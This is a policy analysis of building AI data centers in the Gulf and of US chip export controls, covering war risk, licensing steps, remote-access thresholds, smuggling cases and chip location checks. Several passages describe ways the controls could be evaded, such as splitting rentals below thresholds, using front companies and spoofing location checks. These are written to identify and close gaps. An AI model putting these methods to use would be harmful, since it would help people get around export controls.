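The Gulf's electricity is also limited. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, notes that the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

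The Gulf's other attraction, speed, is worth far more. A lab that gets a $6 billion cluster a year earlier gains a year of work from chips that lose value quickly. But Stargate UAE hasn't been unusually fast so far. Khazna needed about 19 months after the announcement to finish buildings for 200 megawatts, and a war interrupted the work. xAI started Colossus 2 in early 2025 and had 946 megawatts by August 2026. To get power quickly, it put gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly for faster approval. Few American developers can do the same everywhere they build, so Gulf capacity can still be a useful addition.

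The best public argument for building in the Gulf states is that they will build AI data centers anyway, and that American partners can keep Chinese suppliers out. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology. It also agreed to invest in Stargate sites in the United States. If American companies had refused, Huawei could have stepped in, and the US government would have had fewer ways to check what happened to the technology.

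This is a good argument for letting Nvidia sell chips to G42 under strict conditions, but a weaker one for placing a frontier lab's weights in Abu Dhabi, because the UAE could use American chips to run less sensitive models. OpenAI could answer that chips alone would not have won over the UAE, and that the promise of its models made the offer attractive. That may be true, but it would also mean that OpenAI had more bargaining power than it seems to have used, and could have insisted on older models or a ban on police use.

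### What the war did

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. Within days, drones "directly struck" two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and another strike damaged one in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires damaged more equipment.

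Cloud companies divide a region into several zones so that customers can keep a second copy of their data nearby. The method works when one building catches fire or loses power. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, explains that it failed during the war in the Middle East because attacks hit several sites at once.

Amazon still hadn't recovered from the Iranian strikes six months later. In September, it told customers that it couldn't restore data stored only in one of its three UAE zones, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Its Bahrain region was effectively offline. Most customers had moved to other regions using backups or copying data they could still reach. Amazon is replacing the equipment and says it will stay in both countries.

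A lab could protect its weights in the same way, by keeping copies elsewhere, but it could not quickly replace 86,000 chips. Its main loss would therefore be computing power.

Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames Washington for making the data centers serve both military and civilian purposes. That may explain some of Iran's choices, but a lab couldn't protect a data center just by refusing military customers. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, which was still under construction and had no customers. The site is also near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war.

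The UAE responded by redesigning the campus. According to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the first phase will go ahead with added protection, while the rest will probably be spread across the country. Officials are considering underground buildings, blast-resistant concrete, drone and missile interceptors, and more backup power. They might put the most sensitive data, including the military's, inside mountains. G42 told Reuters that the project was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviews the details.

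These changes would make the sites harder to destroy, but some would also make the host harder to supervise. Inspectors would have to visit many places instead of one, and the UAE's armed forces would have good reasons to control access to a site with air defenses. Spreading out the chips would also make the campus less useful for training a single large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly during training. The distance between chips matters much less for answering users' requests.

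The Iran war has not driven investors out of the Gulf. The Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) reports that companies in Abu Dhabi kept building after taking steps to protect their workers at the height of the war, and that Humain still plans more than 6 gigawatts of data centers and hopes to raise an initial $2.5 billion for them. But negotiators now scrutinize force majeure clauses, which excuse a party from its obligations after events it can't control, much more closely, according to Law360's *How Iran War Is Complicating Middle East Data Center Deals*. A lab should make sure its contract lets it stop paying rent if a missile destroys the data center.

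### How much to build, and for what

The risk of war alone can outweigh the savings from cheap electricity. If a $6 billion site has even a 1% chance of being destroyed each year, the expected annual loss is $60 million, slightly more than the $53 million saved on power. After the attacks on Amazon, 1% looks too low. The owner of the buildings and chips would bear most of that loss, so G42 may be protecting OpenAI from part of it, but OpenAI would still lose the computing power.

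How much a lab depends on its host state is determined mostly by the size of the data center. OpenAI's Abilene site is four times as large as the 200-megawatt first phase in Abu Dhabi, so OpenAI could lose that phase without a crisis. A full gigawatt in Abu Dhabi would be larger than Abilene is today. If OpenAI had committed that capacity to customers and had none in reserve, Abu Dhabi could hurt it badly by switching off the power.

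On this evidence, a lab can reasonably defend using a modest site in the UAE to serve local customers with models whose theft it could tolerate. The case for training its newest models there is poor, because cheap power saves too little money and no available safeguard reliably protects weights from a government that controls the building for years. These reasons support Amodei's decision to keep Anthropic's training out of the region while taking Gulf money, whether or not taking the money was right.

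Someone who thinks the UAE is a dependable ally will accept more risk than this, and the UAE has a great deal to lose if it is caught stealing from an American company. But theft of the weights might never be detected, and a data center lasts longer than most governments stay on good terms.

OpenAI will soon have to decide how far to expand, because G42 is preparing the next phase before the first is in regular operation. OpenAI could make each new phase depend on the results of the last. Before expanding, it would have outside experts try to steal a test model from the site, with the same physical access the landlord has. It would also have to show that it could move every customer elsewhere within a day. If the experts succeeded or the move took longer than a day, OpenAI would stop at 200 megawatts.

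## Working out whether chips need a US export license

Khazna can build a data center in Abu Dhabi without US approval, but anyone exporting advanced American chips to it first has to work out whether the shipment needs a license. The exporter is usually Nvidia, a server maker or a cloud company. The AI lab also has to understand the answer, because it knows who will use the chips and loses the computing capacity if the exporter gets the answer wrong.

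### Five questions for the exporter

As of December 2026, an exporter has to work through these steps:

1. Classify the chip. The Export Administration Regulations give each controlled product a code. The most powerful AI chips fall under 3A090.a, a weaker group under 3A090.b, and computers containing them mostly under 4A090. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A data center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more belongs in the top group. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has more than three times that.
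2. Find the destination. Some countries need a license for almost any buyer.
3. Find the recipient's ultimate parent. If its headquarters is in China, another arms-embargoed state or Macau, the sale needs a license wherever the chips are going.
4. Ask who will use the computing power. A data center with no Chinese owners may still need a license if it rents enough of its chips to Chinese companies.
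5. Look for an exception, such as a place on BIS's list of approved recipients in the UAE.

Any one of the destination, the buyer's parent company and the user can create a license requirement. A shipment to Japan normally doesn't need a license, but it does if the buyer is a Tokyo subsidiary of a Chinese company.

| Destination | License for the most powerful chips? | Main ways around it |
|---|---|---|
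| China and Macau | Yes | None for most buyers; BIS reviews some chips case by case |
| Saudi Arabia and Qatar | Yes | None for most buyers; Commerce has agreed to authorize up to 300,000 chips for Qatar |
| UAE | Yes | Government agencies and ten named companies |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Yes, since November 19, 2026 | Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent, if the exporter files reports |
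| Japan and most of Europe | No | Not needed, unless the parent or the user creates a requirement |

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) switched from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200, if the exporter meets certain conditions.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

Some of the confusion about these requirements comes from a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* set out a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with countries in tiers. It also introduced a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. Its exceptions included one for limited amounts of computing power and a single authorization that would have let approved American and allied companies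 build data centers in most of the world, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. After protests from industry and partner governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It drafted a replacement in March 2026 but withdrew it. BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its entry for model weights, on November 19, 2026, Morrison Foerster reports.

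### Chinese buyers outside China

The Diffusion Rule therefore stayed in the regulations for a year and a half without being enforced, and exporters had to guess which older requirements had lapsed with it. The most important of these concerned Chinese companies abroad. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), had required a license to export advanced chips to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed state or Macau, even if the buyer was elsewhere. The Diffusion Rule moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into its new worldwide system. When BIS stopped enforcing that system, sellers could wonder whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore now counted as an ordinary Singaporean customer.

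On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the 2023 requirement had applied all along, because it predated the Diffusion Rule. A few days later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* that officials worried Chinese firms had already acquired Nvidia's Blackwell chips through overseas subsidiaries.

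If BIS is right that the requirement never lapsed, any such sale without a license broke the rules, even if the seller honestly misread them. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advises companies that find past mistakes to consider reporting themselves. But BIS let genuine data center operators that already had the chips and otherwise followed the rules keep using them "until further notice", so the guidance did more to prevent new sales than to undo old ones.

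To apply the parent test, a seller must trace who ultimately owns a customer. Crowell & Moring recommends that sellers do this for their whole customer base. This is straightforward for a subsidiary that appears in its parent's accounts, but much harder for a new company in Singapore with a Singaporean director, Chinese lenders and one Chinese customer. That company may have no Chinese parent, and the seller would find the Chinese connection only by asking where the company's money came from and who would use the chips.

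### Buyers in the UAE

Despite the UAE's place in Country Group A:5 since July 2026, advanced chips can go there without a license only if BIS has approved the recipient. The Federal Register lists those it has approved:

- All UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces.
- Two Emirati companies, G42 and its cloud business Core42, until April 6, 2027.
- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

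BIS cited the defense and trade ties behind the UAE's new status, its "key role" in the US campaign against Iran (Operation Epic Fury), and a technology agreement the two governments signed in May 2025. These reasons explain why an ally's army gets chips without a license. They would not persuade anyone who judges customers by what they might do with the technology, because by that standard an army needs more checking than the state oil company, which still has to apply for a license.

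OpenAI's position is the easiest to work out. The GB300 chips for Stargate UAE are in the top group, and exporting them to the UAE normally requires a US license. But OpenAI is American and on the list, so its supplier needs no license as long as the final recipient and everyone who counts as an end user of the chips are also approved.

Because of that condition, it matters who will own the chips in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI and its partner Oracle are both on the list with no expiry date, but G42's approval runs out in April 2027 unless it has become a US company by then or BIS has approved it again. Becoming a US company is a strange requirement for G42, since the UAE's national security adviser controls it. G42's subsidiary Khazna isn't named, and BIS expressly extended approval to subsidiaries only for the American companies. OpenAI would be wise to have itself or Oracle named as the recipient,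 especially for later phases, whose chips will probably arrive after G42's approval expires.

An Emirati hospital group that isn't on the list and wants 64 H100s to read scans needs a license, even if it has no Chinese owners and doesn't plan to rent out the machines. The July rule has no exception for small orders. The group's supplier can apply for the license, and the group can also ask BIS to add it to the list. The commerce secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the national security adviser, and BIS has another five days to pass on the decision. The officials weigh US national security and foreign policy interests, including how well the applicant can follow the rules and whether it has done so before.

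The hospital group might do better to rent its 64 chips from a listed company such as Microsoft. BIS has long held that renting out computing power isn't an export, so this would probably be lawful without a separate license. Renting would also leave the chips with an operator that BIS already knows. If the machines would be reserved for the hospital group alone, it should confirm that it wouldn't need a separate license, since it would then look more like an end user of the chips.

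MGX needs a license for chips in the UAE because it isn't on the list and the exemption for government agencies excludes state-owned corporations. But BIS wrote that it "intends to favorably review" applications involving MGX, so in practice the firm can expect to get its chips. Its supplier still has to apply, and BIS can attach conditions more easily than it could for a recipient that needs no license. BIS gave no separate reason for favoring MGX over other unlisted Emirati companies.

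MGX should find it even easier to buy chips outside the UAE. For the campus it is developing in France with Mistral and Bpifrance, neither the location nor MGX's Emirati ownership would trigger a license requirement, because the parent test covers only arms-embargoed states and Macau. MGX would need permission to install the same chips in Abu Dhabi. BIS is treating the UAE as a place chips might be smuggled from, not as an owner it distrusts. That is a reasonable approach to smuggling, but it doesn't address Amodei's worry about who controls the supply chain.

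### When a Chinese company rents

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could usually rent it. BIS concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that its export rules didn't cover providing computing power over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). That position made sense when the typical customer was renting office software, but much less once a company could train a powerful model on thousands of rented chips in another country.

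The November rule requires a license to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies from arms-embargoed states or Macau. It does not restrict most cloud computing. In export law, "knowing" something includes being aware that it is highly probable, and deliberately avoiding the evidence is no defense.

The control also applies if the data center takes on a Chinese customer after the chips arrive. The owner or operator then needs the license, even if it had no part in the original sale. BIS reviews applications case by case, so it doesn't automatically refuse those involving a Chinese customer.

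"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP. To turn that into H100s:

1. The H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers.
2. Multiplying by 16 bits gives a TPP of 15,832. Using 8-bit numbers gives the same result, because the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long.
3. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so the 758th chip takes a data center over the threshold.

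Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for calculations that skip zeros, a technique called sparsity. BIS's measure excludes these speeds, and using them by mistake would give a limit of about 379 H100s instead of 758. The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100, so it has the same limit. The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, which lowers the limit to 334 chips, or fewer than five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

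Suppose a Malaysian company with no Chinese owners runs a data center in Johor with 2,000 H100s and rents 800 of them to a Chinese AI company. Those 800 chips have a combined TPP of about 12.7 million, which is over the threshold.

If the arrangement began before the rule came out, the operator has until February 17, 2027 to get a license. If it doesn't get one, it has to reduce the customer to 757 chips or end the contract. An operator that carries on without a license will "face future export restrictions", which is a serious threat to a company that wants newer chips but less so if it already has all it needs.

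If the operator wants to buy more H100s for the same customer, the new chips need a license both because they are going to Malaysia and because a Chinese company will use them. A US-headquartered cloud company in Johor would be exempt from the destination requirement, but would still need a license because of the Chinese customer. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the exemption depends on monthly reports.

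The November control also applies to companies on the UAE list. It restricts particular uses and users, and BIS stated in July that being on the list doesn't override such restrictions. G42 or OpenAI would therefore need a license to rent 800 H100s in Abu Dhabi to a Chinese company, although neither needs one to receive the chips.

Splitting the order between buildings doesn't necessarily avoid the license requirement. If the Chinese company rented 400 chips in Johor and 400 in Thailand, the operator would have to add them together if the two sites were "linked", meaning they shared work and data as a single system. The rule is less clear when ten unrelated Chinese customers each rent 100 chips in the same building. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the control in terms of power provided to "an entity", while the law firm Morrison Foerster describes a threshold for access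 by "companies". A cautious operator would add the customers together and ask BIS for an answer. The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, and it would be useful for comments to raise this question.

### What the threshold allows

A Chinese company that stayed just under the limit, with 757 H100s running at 40% of top speed, would need about two years to match the usual estimate of the computing used to train GPT-4. But Chinese labs have learned to train good models with far less computing. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, released in December 2024. It used H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. A company with 757 chips could supply that many chip-hours in about five months. DeepSeek's figure leaves out failed experiments and earlier research, which usually need much more computing than the final run.

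The threshold should therefore make it hard to train a leading 2026 model on one rented cluster abroad, but not to train a useful smaller model. Renting 757 H100s at $2 an hour per chip costs about $13 million a year, so a large Chinese company could afford to rent that many from each of several unconnected operators.

Those clusters would count as linked if they were connected to train one large model, but each could answer users' questions on its own. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to train models in China and run them overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

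A Chinese company could also say that it was using the chips for a commercial recommender system, which chooses the products or videos that people see. The rule exempts these systems because BIS considers them less dangerous, but the same H100s can train a language model. An operator that relies on the customer's description may never notice that the chips are being used for training, so the contract should give it the right to check how they are used.

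The rule has already had some effect. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers delayed or canceled in the rule's first weeks. Some of that business may go ahead later with a license. AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reports that Singapore's government responded cautiously in public, with its ministries saying they were studying the details.

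The way BIS made the change raises a fairness problem. Operators that rented chips to Chinese companies before November could point to the bureau's published opinions, yet Morrison Foerster reports that BIS made "contestable" assertions in the new rule about the legal status of those earlier arrangements. If BIS punished operators for relying on its advice, companies would have less reason to trust its guidance. The fairness objection is weak for operators that knew their customer was a front for a barred buyer, because the bureau's opinions on renting never allowed a false name on a purchase.

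The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also announced that the rule had been written by the Treasury and the National Security Council, which advises the president. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan that he had never seen this before. Exporters have another reason to get answers to difficult questions in writing, since the officials who answer them may not have chosen the rule's wording.

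### How chips reach the wrong user

An exporter can follow all five steps correctly and still send chips to China, because nearly all the information it relies on comes from the customer. A smuggler can set up a company in a country where buyers attract little attention, order servers for a data center there, and then ship them to China. A Chinese lab can also use the chips remotely through a company that hides who the customer is. Remote use leaves less evidence because no chips are shipped to China.

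Some false buyers are easy to spot. One warning sign is a company founded six months ago ordering 10,000 H100s. Another is payment from an unrelated firm. Running that many chips takes around 14 megawatts of electricity, so the seller can ask to see the buyer's contract with the power company and visit the building where the chips will be installed. These checks cost little compared with the chips, but the seller has to be willing to lose the sale.

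The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China, shows why that willingness matters. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that a Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, helped broker $12 billion in chip deals between the company and Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. A headline in The Information, shown beside its article *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, puts the chip sales to China that these ties made possible at more than $7 billion.

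Much of this is still suspicion, and the two sums aren't comparable, because $12 billion is the value of all the deals and The Information's figure is for sales to China. Even so, US export controls rely on Nvidia to investigate its own customers, and its chief executive had a personal relationship with someone who worked for one of its largest customers. A company in that position should have someone outside the sales team, who doesn't report to the chief executive, decide whether to approve the customer.

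Johnson calls Megaspeed a Chinese company, while Raw Story's *'Zero effect!' Expert spots critical flaw in Trump admin's toothless chips crackdown* (2026) calls it Singaporean. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent is Chinese, its purchases of advanced chips have needed licenses since November 2023. If not, Nvidia could have lawfully sold to it in Singapore, and Megaspeed could have lawfully rented the chips to Chinese customers until November 2026. Shipping the chips to China without a license would have been illegal in either case.

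The November rule was the government's first policy response to the scandal, according to *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026). Commerce then put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which should have cut it off from American technology. Raw Story reports that Chris McGuire, an export control expert, said the listing "has ZERO effect!" because the department had left out the key provision. If he is right, companies could still sell to Megaspeed, though a careful seller would refuse.

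Even a well-written listing names only one company, and its owners can open another. In 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to deal with this by extending its restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) then put the change on hold. The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, so a seller dealing with a listed company's affiliate should confirm the current rules with BIS before shipping.

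Nobody outside the smuggling networks knows how many chips have reached China, but SemiAnalysis estimates the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. That would be about 1.1 million chips if they were all H100s, which use roughly 1.4 kilowatts each with their share of the server, or about 650,000 if they were all B300s, which use 2.3 kilowatts. Either number is more than twice what the United States has agreed to authorize for Qatar through 2028. The 1.5 gigawatts is more than seven times the power of the first phase of Stargate UAE.

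This estimate comes from a single firm and could be well off. As a rough comparison, Stargate UAE costs about $30 billion per gigawatt, including the buildings. At that price, the more than $7 billion of Megaspeed sales that The Information reports would pay for about a quarter of a gigawatt, or somewhat more if the money bought only servers. Megaspeed could therefore account for a noticeable part of SemiAnalysis's total, but it would take several other companies like it to make up the rest.

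If the true figure is even half as high, chips diverted through private companies have given China far more computing power than it could get by taking over the 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi. The Gulf sites are still risky, mainly because model weights could be stolen from them. But the comparison suggests that BIS should spend more of its effort on little-known buyers in trading hubs than on G42, which American officials already watch closely.

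### Checking where the chips are

BIS relies mostly on paperwork and occasional visits to learn where chips have gone. Visits can work well if inspectors choose machines at random. If a buyer has secretly shipped away a tenth of its servers, an inspector who picks 30 at random from the full list of serial numbers has about a 96% chance of picking at least one that is missing. The inspector has to read the serial numbers from the machines themselves, because an empty case looks much like a full one. The harder part is getting into thousands of buildings in dozens of countries, which often requires permission from a government that wants the business to continue.

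Several engineers and members of Congress have proposed having the chips report their own location. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in 2025, would require this for advanced chips that leave the country. GPS is a poor fit, since its signals barely reach the inside of a data center and are easy to fake. A better method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A trusted server sends the chip a random number.
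2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it, and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and the time. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 kilometers of distance.

A chip in Johor should reply to a server in Singapore within a few milliseconds. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometers away by fiber, or 1,500 kilometers even if the signal traveled at the speed of light. The nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is almost 2,000 kilometers from Singapore. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply but can't make it seem closer. The check also doesn't require any information about what the chip is working on.

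This method needs trusted servers in many places, and it works only if the chip's key stays secret. Someone who extracted the key could use a small device in Johor to answer the servers in place of a chip in Shenzhen. The TEE.fail attack shows that extracting keys is sometimes possible, though doing it for thousands of chips would be slow and expensive. A smuggler can more easily keep the chips offline. BIS would then have to treat a long silence as a warning and send an inspector, while allowing honest operators time to fix a broken connection.

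Nvidia has resisted any requirement for a remote "kill switch" that would let someone turn its chips off, arguing that hackers could use it too. That is a good objection to a kill switch but a much weaker one to a location check, which only needs the chip to answer a message. Nvidia has developed location-check software that customers can choose to install. Since smugglers won't install it, it mainly helps honest companies prove that they are honest.

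Chips that report to an American server may also be harder to sell abroad. Chinese officials questioned Nvidia in 2025 about possible back doors in its chips, and buyers in other countries may have similar doubts. A government that thinks American chips are used to spy on it has more reason to buy from Huawei. BIS could reduce that problem by publishing the software for outside experts to examine and letting a partner country run the trusted servers on its own territory, with American inspectors able to test them.

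Location checks would be an inexpensive safeguard for the next phase in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI and G42 both want Washington to keep approving chips, and neither gains anything if a rack disappears, so they could offer the checks before BIS demanded them. The checks wouldn't help with chips that have already reached China, because their owners will never install the software.

Location checks also can't show who is using a chip. In the Johor example, all 2,000 H100s would pass the check while a Chinese company used 800 of them. To detect this, BIS would need the operator's customer and billing records, and someone would have to verify that the names in them were real.

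## Bargaining over access to chips

Because the US government can refuse to license chip exports, it can ask for something in return for approving them. The Trump administration has asked Gulf states to invest in American data centers, and it charges a 25% tariff on chips bound for China. A lab that wants to build data centers abroad therefore depends on both the written rules and what the host country is willing to offer.

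### A dollar for a dollar

In May 2025, the United States and the UAE agreed on terms for the chips that would fill the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Washington planned to approve up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. In return, the UAE would match the value of the chips with investment in the United States, according to *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025), a Bloomberg report in The Star. The UAE had also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, but had not broken that sum down by project.

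The administration released the chips in installments. In October 2025, BIS approved several billion dollars' worth after the UAE made concrete plans for an equal investment, but none were for G42. A month later, the Commerce Department let G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, according to the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026). But G42 had sought 100,000 a year and Humain had advertised 600,000 over three years, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

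Reports differ on what the UAE must match with investment in the United States. The Star reports that it must match the value of the chips. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* describes a dollar invested in American AI infrastructure for every dollar the UAE spends on AI infrastructure at home, which would include buildings and power equipment. For the first phase of Stargate UAE, matching all infrastructure spending would mean investing about $6 billion. Matching only the chips would mean about $4 billion, if they make up two-thirds of the cost.

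Tom's Hardware calculates that such terms would double the price of the hardware for other countries. That overstates the cost to a rich buyer, which would own whatever it invested in. If $6 billion in American data centers earned two percentage points a year less than the UAE's next-best investment, the condition would cost the UAE $120 million a year. A country without spare capital would have to borrow the $6 billion or give up the chips. The condition therefore favors wealthy states, regardless of how they are governed or what they do with the technology, and Abu Dhabi can meet it much more easily than a poor democracy can.

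The condition may also bring in little new money. At Stargate UAE's cost per gigawatt, 500,000 chips and the buildings to hold them would cost about $35 billion, while the UAE had already pledged an average of $140 billion a year. Abu Dhabi's MGX was backing American AI projects before the deal because it expected to profit from them. The condition could still steer Emirati money into data centers rather than, say, real estate.

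Washington gave up much of its leverage in July 2026, when it let G42 and the UAE government receive chips without a license. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2026) reports that the UAE "reaffirmed" its promise of matching investment, but BIS can no longer hold back the next shipment if the investment is late. It would have to take G42 off the approved list or refuse to renew its place in April 2027, and either step would cause a much bigger dispute than delaying a license.

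Just Security argued that the United States got little for this concession. The UAE appears to have made no new security commitments, although its officials reportedly promised that G42 would become a US company with mostly American owners. Just Security also warned that Chinese companies could now use chips in the UAE remotely, because the limits on remote use had been conditions of the old licenses. BIS closed part of that gap with its November rule on remote access.

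### The draft rule of March 2026

In early 2026, the Commerce Department considered extending the Gulf approach worldwide. Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters on March 5 that a draft tied the conditions to the size of the installation. The power figures below assume 2.3 kilowatts per chip.

| Chips | Approximate power | What the draft would have required |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 2 MW | A simplified review, with a possible exemption from licensing |
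| Up to 100,000 | 230 MW | Assurances from the buyer's government to the US government |
| Up to 200,000 | 460 MW | Possible visits by US export control officials as well |
| 200,000 or more | Over 460 MW | Investment in American AI data centers, security guarantees, or both |

The exemption for small installations would have required the exporter to monitor the chips and the buyer to run software that prevented the chips from being linked into a larger cluster. Without that software, a buyer could have combined the chips from many small orders.

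It is unclear whether the top step would require both investment and security guarantees. Alper and Nellis describe it as one or the other, while Tom's Hardware's *US gov't preps sweeping export controls for Nvidia, AMD AI hardware*, which summarizes a Bloomberg report, describes both. It also explains that the 200,000 figure would count the chips one company operated in one country. The first phase of Stargate UAE, with about 86,000 chips, would have fallen well below that number, but the full gigawatt would have been more than double it.

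President Biden's Diffusion Rule exempted close allies from most restrictions, but this draft rule did not. If Mistral had operated a gigawatt of Nvidia chips in France, the French government might have had to negotiate with Washington and promise to invest in the United States. Saif Khan, a former Biden official at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Reuters that the draft rule could help stop the diversion of chips to China. But he thought its worldwide reach suggested that the administration wanted "negotiation leverage with allies" rather than security.

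The Commerce Department withdrew the draft rule on March 13. Freifeld (2026) reports that the government posting gave no reason and that a former official thought the administration was divided over how to combine AI dominance with national security. A US official told Freifeld that the rule "was always a draft and remains a draft".

The department has since kept negotiating country by country, as it did with Qatar in November. This lets it ask each buyer for what that buyer can best provide. But with a published rule, a lab would have known what its host would be required to offer before choosing a site, and unexplained favors would have been easier to notice.

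### Chips for China, with a tariff

For China, the administration set conditions on the seller. BIS's January 2026 rule, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), allows case-by-case review of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but its newer B200 does not. The exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

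- the sale won't delay any order from an American customer or use factory capacity needed for one;
- its total shipments of the product to China and Macau won't exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States;
- the buyer screens its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test the chips before they leave.

The testing requirement also helps the government collect its money. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan and have to enter the United States for testing, so the government can charge a tariff when they arrive. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains that the 25% tariff covers two narrow ranges of chip performance. The H200 falls in one of them. The tariff exempts chips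 for American data centers, research and startups, but it applies to chips that pass through the country on their way to other foreign customers.

BIS approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies from December 2025 through May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released the figures in November in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). If all the approved chips were H200s, they would have about four-fifths of the computing power of xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, the tariff would raise about $5.5 billion.

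Tencent got approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. The list doesn't by itself bar exports, and Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that the Pentagon added some buyers only after BIS had approved their licenses. The House committee also alleges that Nvidia asked to rely on possible smuggling fronts for some sales.

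Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. That pressure could weaken case-by-case review, which protects security only if officials have time to examine the cases.

Very few of these chips seem to have reached China by the summer. Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). The entries in the committee's records are labeled "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026).

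This was partly because Beijing was bargaining too. Mayer Brown cites reports from January that Chinese customs had stopped clearing H200s and that officials had told companies to buy them only if necessary. China later allowed the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent under its own import licenses, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), but most of the chips the US allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland.

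The 25% tariff doesn't fit well with either side's view of these sales. If H200s would help China's army, they would help just as much after Nvidia had paid the tariff. The tariff also works against the aim of keeping China dependent on American technology, because it makes H200s more expensive and so encourages buyers to choose Huawei. It makes most sense as a way for the government to take a share of the revenue from sales it had already decided to allow.

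### The case for exporting

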